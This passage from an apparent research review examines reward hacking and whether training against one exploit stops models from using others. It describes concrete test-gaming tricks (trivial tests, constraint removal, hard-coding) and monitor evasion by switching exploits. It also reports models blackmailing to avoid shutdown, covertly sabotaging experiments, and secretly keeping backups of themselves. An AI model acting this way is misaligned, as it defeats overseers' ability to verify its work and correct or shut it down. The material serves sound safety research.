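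Some evidence suggests that a single tendency can spread across domains. In *Countdown-Code*, models that had learned to cheat in an arithmetic game also cheated on ordinary programming problems, at rates of 10% to 14% on the harder of two problem sets after reinforcement learning. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, training a model to game code tests raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy, and training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. These results show misbehavior spreading, and the effect of a penalty may not spread in the same way, but they suggest that a held-out route in another domain is worth trying.

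### What a varied set of opportunities looks like

The broadest public example is the suite of eight settings in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026). Specification gaming is largely another name for reward hacking.

| Setting | Opportunity | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Withhold the rating link from hostile customers | Leaving out the link more often for hostile customers than for friendly ones |
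| Email assistant | Hide an email that recommends a replacement for the assistant | Hiding it more often than an email recommending a replacement for a Slack assistant |
| Data entry | Invent an answer to a task whose file is empty | An answer that passes the check without mentioning the gap |
| Sales | Log invalid sales | Reaching a quota that valid sales cannot reach |
| Programming (an easy and a hard setting) | Satisfy a test that expects a wrong result | Passing every test, including the wrong one |
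| Multiple choice, score revealed | Pick a wrong answer that the grader is said to favor | Picking it |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Pick a misaligned action that earns high reward | Picking it |

The customer-service and email settings include a matched condition in which the same action does not benefit the model. An assistant that hides every email about new software would therefore score zero. Testers of held-out routes could copy this design to distinguish pursuit of the outcome from a general habit.

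Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every frontier model they tested gamed a majority of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least. They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which included mathematics and coding problems. Gaming increased in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The average relative increase was 301% in the settings they class as coding, which include data entry, and 43% in the others. The effect therefore reached settings that look nothing like programming, but it was much stronger in those close to the training. If a penalty spreads as unevenly, a tester who holds out only coding routes will overestimate how far it carries over.

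The suite has limits as a novel-opportunity test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did not train any model against gaming, so their results don't measure carry-over. They made the exploits easy enough for weaker models to carry out, and they acknowledge that the suite may miss more complex hacks by stronger models. The eight settings are routes to one outcome only if the tester defines that outcome as broadly as "a high score by unintended means". With that definition, a tester could penalize gaming in the programming settings and hold out the rest for testing.

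### Why nobody can certify that a route is new

Language models are trained on text that describes many exploits. Researchers have written about specification gaming for years, and since late 2024 they have published many cases of reasoning models doing it. A model may therefore recognize a route that testers consider new as a well-known form of cheating. If it then declines, it may do so because training suppressed anything that people call cheating.

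Published tests can also become training data. *Terminal Wrench* is a public collection of thousands of exploit transcripts, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues released their test suite, and Anthropic released the methods behind *Agentic misalignment*, the original blackmail study. Later models may have been trained on all of this material. One safeguard is a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that evaluators put in their files so that developers can find those files and exclude them from training.

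According to Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), most of the public test sets used to assess Claude Opus 4 were newer than the model's training text, and Anthropic considered all the public sets its claims relied on to be protected by canary strings. But in a sycophancy test that Anthropic had used elsewhere, the canary string was in the collection and not in the test files themselves, and Anthropic was not confident that those files had stayed out of training. It also disclosed that Opus 4 had seen a "negligible number" of examples from a system that generated evaluation scenarios.

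Training that deliberately resembles the test is harder to rule out. The same document describes "alignment-oriented training environments", in which prompts are likely to draw out misbehavior and training can punish it heavily. Anthropic wanted to use more of them. That is sensible for a developer who wants a safer model, but each new environment leaves testers with fewer held-out situations. A canary string doesn't help here, because the developer has copied the idea of the scenario and not the file.

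The Haiku 4.5 card describes a test that used coding problems from Anthropic's own training distribution, chosen because earlier models had often hacked them. Claude Haiku 3.5 hacked 60% of these problems and Claude Haiku 4.5 hacked only 6%. On a separate set of impossible tasks, the rates were 33% and 30%. We would expect this pattern if training had mostly taught the newer model not to hack familiar problems. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the two models differ in many other ways and an impossible task leaves no honest way to succeed.

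Testers can write the route after the developer has finished collecting training data, keep it private, and ask the developer to search its training environments for the outcome rather than for particular files. Outsiders can't do that search. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the training of the frontier models they tested, so they could not tell how much of the gaming came from exploits that training had reinforced. Testers can usually claim only that someone looked for overlap in specified places and found none.

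### Planted, searched for, or found by the model

Planted routes are loopholes that the tester builds into a task, as in the eight settings above. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) plants them in longer tasks where an agent uses several tools. It compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling trained with reinforcement learning, on identical tasks in identical environments, and R1-Zero hacked substantially more. The drawbacks of planting are that the tester has to think of every route and that a planted loophole can look deliberate.

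Automated search can find routes that testers would not think of. The search behind *Terminal Wrench* ran more than 40,000 trials with several models and prompt variants. Besides the common hollow implementations, it found rarer categories, such as agents that manipulated timers or counters (236 transcripts) and agents that weakened security while reporting that they had complied (80). But a search can also keep repeating one trick. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains attacker models to hide malicious instructions in material that another model reads. The attackers often converged on a narrow class of strategies, and training them against several defenders at once made the attacks more diverse. *GPT-Red* also tested attacks found on one model against eight others. Testers could check held-out routes the same way, since a route that works on only one model may depend on a quirk of that model.

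In other experiments, the tester sets up a situation and leaves the model to find a route itself. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated workplaces in which models did this. In one, managers overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. Over repeated runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined the experiment by several technical methods. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to correct a misleading safety claim. After the simulation blocked its messages to outsiders, it encouraged a human colleague to raise the matter, although the simulated characters had instructions never to suggest outside disclosure.

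Behavior like this is close to what Kenton and colleagues mean by a goal, because the model changes its method when its options change. It is also the hardest kind to score, because the tester cannot measure beforehand how often a control model takes a route that nobody has thought of. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automated way to count the coaching of a colleague, because each step looked reasonable. A good compromise is for the tester to take a route that one model found, check that the control model can use it, and plant it in a later test.

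### Searching again after a repair: the Go experiments

Go gives unusually clear measurements of what search finds after developers repair a known fault. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and plays far better than any human, but earlier researchers had trained an attacker that beat it in 97% of games, even though amateurs could defeat the attacker. In this "cyclic" attack, KataGo formed a ring of stones, failed to detect that the ring was in danger, and lost it.

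Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from hand-made cyclic positions. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat that attacker. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that processes the whole board at once, in case KataGo's reliance on local patterns caused the weakness.

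They then trained new attackers against each defended program, keeping the program's weights frozen. The original attacker never beat the version of KataGo that had practiced on cyclic positions, but after further training against that version, it won 92% of games. This training used 8% as much compute as the defense. Attackers win less often when the defender examines more positions before each move, so the table gives this number, called visits. KataGo needs only 64 visits to play at a superhuman level.

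| Defense | New attacker's win rate | Defender's visits | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic positions, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 | Cyclic |
| Same version | 91% | 512 | "Gift" attack, not cyclic |
| Practice on cyclic positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 | Cyclic, with a larger ring |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% | 65,536 | Cyclic, with a small group inside the ring |
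| Same program, attacker trained separately | 81% | 512 | Cyclic, with an elongated ring |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 | Cyclic, on a crowded board |

The defenses made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the experiments, adds that the attacker in the top row won 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won 4% at 4,096 visits. But a tester who had used only the original attacker would have concluded that KataGo's first repair worked completely.

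Only the gift attack was substantially different. In it, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rules then forbid the recapture it needs. The other attacks varied the size and position of the ring or the stones around it. A person sees little difference between these variants and finds them all about equally easy to counter. Most people would put them near "new wording" on the scale of novelty above, yet programs that had trained on many of them still lost to the next one. Testers should therefore include close variants of the penalized route as well as distant ones, because a model that takes a close variant learned something very superficial from the penalty.

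The starting point of a search can also affect which route it finds. Tseng and colleagues started most of their attackers from the finished cyclic attacker, and all of those found cyclic attacks. They started two others from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the cyclic strategy. One found the gift attack, and the other found a cyclic attack on its own.

A search that finds no route may have missed one. During the nine rounds, three intermediate versions of the program held up fairly well against the attackers trained to beat them. The final attacker beat all three, and the researchers concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck. When a tester reports that no route worked, readers need to know how hard the tester searched.

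These experiments test a vulnerability, not a goal. KataGo's training rewards winning, and every one of these attacks makes it lose. The attackers found both the cyclic positions and the gifts; KataGo was not using them as two routes to the same outcome. The experiments are still relevant to novel-opportunity tests because they show that training against known examples can fix those examples and leave similar weaknesses untouched, and that only a new search aimed at the repaired system will reveal this.

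### How the search affects the numbers

Lynch and colleagues searched for misbehavior as many testers would, by thinking of situations in which an agent's failure would do harm. They wrote these up as simulated deployments and ran them with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model plays the people and systems around the model under test. They read the transcripts, adjusted the scenarios and tried again. When they found a compelling case, they stopped changing the scenario and ran it 20 times on each of about a dozen models, using another model to sort the results.

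In the scenario with the disputed experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, hiding what it had done in 11 and telling the team in 8. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never interfered covertly in 200 runs, but open interference was common, ranging from 2 runs in 20 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 in 20 for Claude Opus 4.6. Covert and open interference should be counted separately, because overriding managers and telling them is quite different from deceiving them.

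The error bars are 95% Wilson intervals, which suit small samples and rates near zero. For a rate p in n runs, with z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Eleven covert cases in 20 runs give a confidence interval of 34% to 74%, and none in 20 gives 0% to 16%. Lynch and colleagues therefore say that 20 runs can show that a behavior recurs in a model but cannot rank the models. The intervals also reflect only random variation between runs of a single scenario, not errors by the judging model or the choice of scenario. The same problem arises when testers treat runs, rather than families of routes, as the sample.

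Lynch and colleagues are most cautious about their choice of scenarios. They developed the disputed-experiment scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it contains details that suited those models. Another model's low rate might mean only that nobody had looked for a version that would elicit the behavior from it. There is no simple correction for this bias, because the models used to refine a scenario do not always misbehave most in it. Lynch and colleagues refined a scenario about concealing fraud largely against Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but Opus 4.5 tampered with records in only 2 of 20 runs, while DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20.

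Comparisons within one model are more reliable. In another experiment, models had to label transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time when the prompt said that the correct label would be used to train such refusals away, and 16.7% of the time when the prompt reversed the consequence. The experimenters had picked transcripts about issues on which Claude models tend to take a moral stand, so they warn against comparing Claude with other companies' models. But both conditions used the same transcripts, so the selection cannot explain why the model changed its labels.

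A novel-opportunity test compares a trained model with a control, and the comparison is fair only if the search for routes treated both alike. Suppose a tester searches with the control and keeps each route that it takes in three trial runs out of three. A route that the control takes half the time will pass this filter one time in eight. If the tester uses those three runs to measure the control's rate, it will come out at 100%. If the trained model also takes the route half the time, the carry-over will then be 0.5, even though training changed nothing. Running both models again on the chosen routes removes this error but not the bias from searching with only one model. The tester should therefore search equally hard with both and pool the routes before the final runs.

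Lynch and colleagues want the next step to be a fixed set of shared scenarios that favors no model family or developer. This would make comparisons fairer, but shared scenarios are the most likely to end up in training data. A new search avoids that problem but makes results harder to compare. Testers probably need both a fixed set that they keep private and a new search, with a stated budget, each time somebody claims to have repaired a model.

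### Why new failures do not show that an old goal survived

In some of the 2025 blackmail scenarios, a model could avoid being shut down by threatening somebody. The Jerusalem Post reports that newer Claude models no longer do this in testing, after Anthropic changed their training. Some of those newer models then misbehaved in the summer 2026 scenarios. The training may have blocked one route and left the models pursuing the same goal by another, but these results alone don't establish that.

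A model could care about stopping an experiment, exposing a safety problem or protecting another model's refusals without caring whether it is shut down. In the fraud scenario, the models that tampered with records were mostly doing what the user asked, which they could do without a goal of their own.

One additional scenario does match the original outcome. An agent that faced shutdown secretly kept a copy of its memory files after its operator told it to remove the backup. But that agent was Gemini, a Google model, so its behavior isn't evidence of what Anthropic's training did to Claude.

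If testers broadened the outcome to "getting its way against the operator's wishes" after seeing the results, many of the new failures would count as routes to it, but almost any later misbehavior would also count as evidence that the old goal survived. A proper test would compare a Claude model from before the change in training, the same model after it, and a control, giving each several ways to avoid replacement without blackmail. Testers could reasonably start with the email assistant that can hide a message recommending its replacement.

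## What happens when one exploit is penalized and others still pay?

When Ward and colleagues penalized one exploit, another grew. The starting rates suggest that the model learned most of the second exploit during the training, which kept rewarding it, so this may not be a case of route blocking.

### Three exploits and a monitor that detects one

The experiment uses the arithmetic game from *Countdown-Code*. The model receives a few numbers and a target, and must write an expression that uses each number exactly once and equals the target. With 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, one answer is 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10. The puzzle comes as two files, one with the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the other with a function that tests the answer. The model returns its own version of both files and earns full reward if its expression passes the test in the files it returned.

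This arrangement allows three exploits:

- **Trivial test.** The model replaces the test function with one that accepts anything.
- **Constraint removal.** It deletes the check that each number appears exactly once, after which 83 − 10 − 10 − 6 passes.
- **Problem substitution.** It changes the puzzle. One model in the original *Countdown-Code* experiments could not reach 57, so it changed the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

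Ward and colleagues' monitor flagged every trivial test and nothing else. The experimenters could count the other two exploits by running a hidden copy of the true test, but they did not use the results in training.

Qwen3-8B was first fine-tuned on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% happened to cheat. The fine-tuned model cheated on 4.7% of attempts. It used a trivial test in 2.0%, constraint removal in 1.6% and problem substitution in 0.8%. After reinforcement learning without a penalty, the model used trivial tests on most attempts. With a penalty for flagged attempts, the final model never used a trivial test, but it removed the constraint check on about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

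A developer with only this monitor would detect no cheating in the penalized model. To work out which model such a developer would choose, Ward and colleagues scored each model by its reward minus twice its rate of flagged cheating. Excluding their own method, the penalized model scored highest, even though it cheated on 28% of attempts.

They saw the same switch in a toy task with SmolLM2-135M, a tiny language model that had to answer questions such as what color a banana is. A correct answer earned 1 point, and on color questions each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" earned another 0.1. The monitor detected all of these words except "indeed". The model came to use both "indeed" and "actually" often when there was no penalty for detected words, but settled on "indeed" when there was one. The switch doesn't require a plan to fool the monitor, because "indeed" was already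 the most common of the four words before training and was the only one that still earned extra reward.

Ward and colleagues chose tasks and monitors for which a penalty would fail in this way, so their results do not show how often it happens in practice. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that penalties from a monitor that errs at random suppress cheating better than those from an equally accurate monitor whose errors follow a pattern. They also cite earlier evidence of the general problem from OpenAI researchers, who reported in 2025 that penalizing flagged reasoning could fail to end reward hacking and lead the model to disguise its reasoning.

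### Why the second exploit may be newly learned

Most of the cheating in the final model was absent at the start. The starting model cheated on 4.7% of attempts in all, so if the penalty had only redirected existing cheating, constraint removal could have risen from 1.6% to at most 4.7%. It rose to about 26%. The data don't rule out that the starting model already had the goal of passing and hadn't yet learned how well editing the test works, but a simpler account also fits the data.

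*Which Loopholes Get Found?* gives such an account. The experimenters trained a small model against AI judges that wrongly accept some worthless answers, such as a lone brace or the words "Thought process:". They calculated each worthless answer's "exposure", mentioned earlier, by multiplying how often the starting model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the main runs, and each time the first exploit was the one with the highest exposure. In four more runs, the experimenters blocked one of the worthless answers by rule, and their predictions, recorded before training, were right about which exploit would take over in three of the four. Training reinforced whichever worthless answer the model most often produced and was rewarded for, and it would be odd to call a lone brace and "Thought process:" two routes to something the model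 wanted.

In the Countdown game, any exploit that works earns full reward, so exposure depends only on how often the starting model uses it. Those rates were 2.0% for trivial tests, 1.6% for constraint removal and 0.8% for problem substitution. The most common exploit took over when nothing was penalized, and the next most common took over when the penalty removed the first. Two results in the predicted order are a weak test, but they can be explained without assuming that the model has a goal.

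The way training scores answers against one another also helps the second exploit. If a share q of the answers to a problem earn full reward and the rest earn nothing, the algorithm reinforces each rewarded answer in proportion to

√((1 − q) ÷ q)

If 12 of 16 answers earn reward, the normalized advantage of each rewarded answer is 0.58. If only 4 do, it is 1.73, three times as much. While many answers in the group earn reward through trivial tests, the occasional answer that removes a constraint is reinforced only weakly. Once the penalty has eliminated trivial tests, fewer answers earn reward, so each constraint removal is reinforced more strongly. Penalizing trivial tests can therefore make the model learn constraint removal faster, even though the penalty doesn't apply to it.

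The starting rates came from the fine-tuning examples. When *Countdown-Code* removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning, even though every loophole was still open. This result fits both readings, because a few cheating examples could teach either one trick or a general willingness to fake a pass. Some evidence suggests that they taught one trick. With the cheating examples included, the same model cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test, while a smaller model that learned to cheat without any examples changed the target every time.

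### How to tell a learned switch from a retained goal

A test for a retained goal has to freeze the model's weights before the second exploit starts to earn reward, or keep that exploit from earning reward throughout training. Freezing the weights after training is too late, because the model has already been rewarded for removing constraints.

Giving the exploit no reward can penalize the behavior the tester meant to hold out. When other answers in the group succeed, an answer that gets no reward falls below the average, and the algorithm makes it less likely. It is better to make the exploit impossible during training. This is easy for problem substitution, because the environment can fill in the numbers and the target itself so that the model cannot change them.

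The tester also needs a model with an established tendency to cheat, so that training has something to remove. Ward and colleagues applied their penalty from the start of reinforcement learning, when trivial tests made up only 2.0% of attempts. A better starting point is a model that has learned to edit the test on most attempts and has never had the chance to change the puzzle. The tester saves this model, measures how often it changes the puzzle when allowed to, and makes two copies. Training then penalizes both copies for any edit to the test. One copy can still earn reward by changing the puzzle's numbers or target, while the other can't change them because the environment fills them in. The tester then stops training both copies and lets them edit everything.

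The extra measurement is how often the second copy changes the puzzle. If the second copy does so often, that would be good evidence that a tendency to fake a pass survived the penalty, because this copy never had the opportunity to change the puzzle in training and so cannot have learned to do it there. If only the first copy changes the puzzle, the switch was newly learned. Results can also fall in between. Suppose the saved model changes the puzzle on 2% of attempts, the first copy on 26% and the second on 10%. The rise from 2% to 10% would be evidence of a retained tendency, and the further 16 points would be the effect of continued reward. The second copy still needs the usual control with unrelated training before carry-over is calculated.

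Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, come closer to this design by changing the grader partway through training. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests and three ways to exploit it: returning an object that compares equal to anything, exiting the program early, and altering the test configuration. When they blocked some exploits, the model switched to whichever ones still earned reward. This leaves the same ambiguity, because the model was still training on the exploits it switched to.

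Beigi and colleagues' other switch is more informative. They replaced the flawed tests with complete ones, so that only correct programs earned full reward, and visible cheating fell. But when asked directly, the model could still explain how a wrong program might pass the flawed tests, and it quickly resumed cheating when those tests returned. Beigi and colleagues describe what persisted as a capability, and they note that a model can also use this understanding cooperatively, to write programs that satisfy both the tests and the task. A model that retains knowledge of how an exploit works can quickly relearn to use it, even if it had no goal of using it in the meantime. Testing the model as soon as the flawed tests returned, before any further training, would show whether it used the exploit unprompted.

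### The penalized model on other programming tasks

Ward and colleagues tested their Countdown models on tasks that were not used in the penalty training. One set consisted of programming exercises from the website LeetCode, rewritten to use the same two-file format. On these exercises, a model can hard-code the answers to the visible test, which is impossible in the Countdown game because each puzzle is a single case.

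| Model | Hard-coded answers | Trivial tests | Tests replaced with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 8.8% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Trained without a penalty | 31.2% | 19.2% | 7.1% |
| Trained with a penalty for trivial tests | 28.8% | 0.4% | 9.6% |

The penalty on trivial tests still worked well in the new setting, but it did almost nothing to reduce hard-coding. Compared with the model trained without a penalty, the reduction is 0.98 for trivial tests and 0.08 for hard-coding. The hard-coding figure is very uncertain because it comes from three training runs and the penalized model's rate has a standard error of about 10 points.

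Hard-coding meets two of the conditions for a held-out route. The model could not have practiced it in the Countdown game, and the experimenters did not train the model on these tasks. But the result does not show that an old goal survived, because the penalized model earned reward through constraint removal during training and could have developed a broader habit of cheating from that. The table shows that the penalty gave no detectable protection against this new exploit while another exploit still earned reward.

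*Countdown-Code*, by contrast, penalized every exploit in its game. Each exploit requires the model to edit something it should leave alone, so comparing the files before and after catches them all. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, raising this penalty cut cheating on HumanEval, another set of programming problems, from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. On LeetCode problems, it fell from 14% to 3%. The cheating counted there was mainly hard-coding, which the penalty had never covered. So a penalty can reduce an exploit it doesn't cover, at least when it covers every exploit that would otherwise be rewarded in training. The two experiments use different models and count cheating differently, so we can't tell how much of the difference in their results comes from coverage. The penalty also ran from the start of reinforcement learning, so it may have prevented a habit from forming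 rather than removed one.

### Confining flagged behavior to removable parameters

Ward and colleagues propose an alternative called GRAFT, which uses the monitor without changing the reward. They add two small sets of neurons to every layer of the model, a "retain" set and a "forget" set. When the monitor flags an attempt, training updates only the forget set, at double strength. After any other attempt, it updates both sets. A flagged exploit gets the same reward as an unflagged one, so the model gains no reward by evading the monitor. When training ends, they delete the forget set. They also train the model on ordinary programming problems with the forget set switched off, so that the rest of the model can work without it.

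In the Countdown game, the model used trivial tests on up to 38% of attempts before the deletion. Afterward, its cheating rate across all methods was 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. When cheating was impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model.

The undetected exploits stayed at or below their starting rates. But they had not become common before the deletion either, so the deletion had little to remove. Ward and colleagues think the trivial tests kept them rare, because a model that already earns its reward one way gains little from finding another. This is the scoring effect described above, but here it helps the developer.

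The toy tasks are a better test, because the model used both detected and undetected exploits during training, and deleting the forget set removed nearly all of both. However, the experimenters also trained the retain set with some penalties on these tasks. The result also depended on what the monitor could detect. When they swapped the words the monitor caught with the ones it missed in an addition task, the final model cheated about 60% of the time.

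In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on agent transcripts from *Terminal Wrench*. Half of the transcripts contained cheating, and they labeled only a fifth of those. After the deletion, the model cheated on none of 99 new tasks, even when the prompt told it to look for exploits, while the untrained model cheated on roughly 30%. This was a single training run, and developers don't always want a model to ignore an explicit request to find exploits.

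Results on the LeetCode tasks hint at what the forget set had learned. The Countdown-trained model hard-coded answers on 30.8% of attempts with its forget set in place and on 7.6% without it, which is close to the starting rate. Hard-coding had been impossible in the Countdown game, so parameters shaped by other kinds of cheating were supporting an exploit the model had never practiced there. This is some evidence of a tendency broader than a single trick, but the tendency was fragile. Ward and colleagues tried five other prompt formats, less like the one used in training, and in four of them the model with its forget set cheated within about 2 points of the starting rate. If the model pursued a fake pass by any available route, its cheating should not depend so heavily on the layout of the prompt.

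### Closing exploits without training

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* changes the environment and keeps the models the same. It compares the average exploit rate across 13 models in an ordinary workspace and in one where engineers have closed common loopholes.

| Change to the environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Hide files that are not needed for the task | 4.1% |
| Randomize file names or intermediate values | 5.2% |
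| Protect the grader and check outputs strictly | 3.8% |
| Verify each step of the work | 4.4% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The models completed 82.8% of tasks, about the same as the 83.2% before. In one case, o3 had found a hidden index of answers to a log-search task and copied it. With the index gone, o3 solved the task honestly by searching the log.

The benchmark does not break down the remaining exploits by type, so it is unclear whether closing one exploit moved other models to another. The totals are evidence against models always switching. The reductions from the four fixes applied separately add up to 8.5 percentage points, while the reduction from applying them together is 5.7. If a model always found a replacement, each fix alone would achieve very little, and the four together would achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. Some switching could still have happened, because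 several fixes may block the same exploit, which would inflate the sum. The benchmark also identifies exploits by fixed rules, so a model that switched to an exploit those rules don't cover would appear to have stopped cheating.

The difficulty of the honest work probably affects what a model does when an exploit is closed. On harder versions of the tasks, with the same exploits available, exploit rates rose in all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8% and o3 from 11.8% to 19.6%, although the smallest increases could be due to chance. In the run where o3 switched to honest work, that work was easy, taking about eight tool calls instead of two. A better check would close one exploit at a time on the harder tasks and count each remaining type of exploit separately.

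## Does training against a misbehavior carry over to untrained situations?

In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. Anthropic had to train this behavior out of later models without knowing which methods would also work outside the scenarios in which the blackmail had appeared. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods.

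The experiments measured misbehavior on three honeypots, staged situations that give a model an apparent chance to misbehave. The model could blackmail somebody in one, sabotage research in another and frame somebody for a crime in the third. Anthropic had pretrained both models tested, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, before it published the blackmail study, so their pretraining data could not have included that study's description of the test. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over the three honeypots.

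To reduce misbehavior on the honeypots, the researchers trained Sonnet 4 on similar dilemmas. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of them, each giving an assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI to escape shutdown. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't take the unethical option and fine-tuned the model on them. Misbehavior fell only to 15%, even though the training examples closely resembled the test.

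The researchers then improved the responses by adding instructions to the prompt of the model that wrote them. These encouraged the model, for example, to work openly within established rules and to leave final decisions to humans. The researchers removed the instructions before training. In the new responses, the assistant still declined the bait but more often explained its ethical reasons. Training on these transcripts cut misbehavior to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data cut it to about 1%.

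| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of data | Misbehavior on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | about 30M tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with better reasoning | about 29M tokens | about 3% |
| More refusals with better reasoning | about 85M tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3M tokens | about 1% |

The explanations probably account for most of the drop from 15% to 3%, because both datasets show the assistant making the same choice. The researchers repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 transcripts per dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the drop.

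None of this honeypot training reduced misbehavior on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, a held-out evaluation that covers a wider range of failures. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it lowers the score on the honeypots without making the model much safer elsewhere, so developers lose a way to detect a problem that mostly remains.

The advice data in the last row did better. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so they look much less like the honeypots. Training on them worked as well on the honeypots as training on 28 times as much honeypot data, and the resulting model had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on the assessment.

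Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not Claude Opus 4.5, on the artificial dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmails anyone in the original test, but it misbehaves much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The two models also differ in other ways, so this gap may have other causes. Anthropic's summer 2026 case studies found other kinds of failure in other simulated settings.

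### What the honeypot results show about goals

The 1% on the honeypots and the lack of improvement on the assessment measure different things. In both the training dilemmas and the blackmail test, the assistant could keep itself running or advance the goal in its instructions. If the dilemmas had offered only sabotage, blackmail would have been a held-out route to the same outcomes. But Kutasov and colleagues deliberately made the dilemmas resemble the honeypots, and they give one average for all three honeypots. The 1% therefore mainly measures carry-over to close variants of the training dilemmas.

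The assessment covers a range of other misbehaviors. A model could lose any tendency to resist shutdown and still help a user do something harmful, so the lack of improvement isn't evidence that the old goal survived. It does suggest that the model learned something narrow from the dilemmas.

These experiments mostly used fine-tuning on examples, not penalties. Kutasov and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on the same prompts has had similar effects.

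One excerpt in *Teaching Claude Why* comes closer to showing whether a trained model would pursue the same goal by other means. After training on the advice data, a model in the blackmail scenario listed five options. It rejected blackmail as unethical, and it rejected telling the company's leaders about the affair for the same reason. The fifth option was to preserve itself by technical means or legitimate persuasion. The model raised no ethical objection to this option, but noted that a colleague's attempt at persuasion had already failed and that it had no access to technical systems beyond email. It then decided to comply, reasoning that the company had reached the decision legitimately.

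This model's written reasoning fits two explanations for its choice. It may have respected the company's decision, or it may have complied because it had run out of acceptable options. A tester could give it the missing access to help tell which. In the first case it should leave the servers alone, and in the second it might copy itself.

### Do models fall back on pretraining?

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the original blackmail. Anthropic's behavioral training might have accidentally encouraged it. It might have been a side effect of training for something else, such as coding. Or the safety training might have had gaps, where the model fell back on what it had learned from predicting enormous amounts of text in pretraining.

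They now think the gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data came from ordinary chat, with no examples of an agent using tools. In their view, a model in an unfamiliar agentic scenario treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as the AI in such a story would. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) calls what the model falls back on the "alignment prior", the distribution of aligned and misaligned behavior that a pretrained model draws on when a prompt asks it to play a particular character.

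Two experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers changed the AI's name in the research-sabotage scenario. Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more under a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the character called Claude. Its rate of misbehavior was still quite high under its own name, so this is only a partial explanation.

In the other, they changed the prior itself by training a base model (one that has had only pretraining) on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then on generic chat transcripts. The model misbehaved less than one trained without the stories, even though the stories did not target blackmail or the other honeypots. With a larger collection that added documents about the constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave), the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

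Their case against the other two explanations is weaker. They ran reinforcement learning on a small Claude model from several starting points, and alignment improved even in the run without the new documents. They infer that Anthropic's training was not the source of the blackmail. But these runs used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so they provide little evidence about whether training for coding or other skills had made Claude 4 worse.

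OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) is less encouraging about how far a changed prior reaches. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 synthetic documents about AIs that choose the aligned action, another on as many documents about AIs that choose the misaligned action, and the third on neither set. They then gave all three the same training in mathematics, coding and related reasoning, with no safety training.

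The three versions ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. The two versions trained on documents scored about the same on five of seven chat tests, and on one of the other two, the version trained on documents about misaligned AIs did better. The average scores of all three versions did not differ significantly on agentic tasks, such as coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating.

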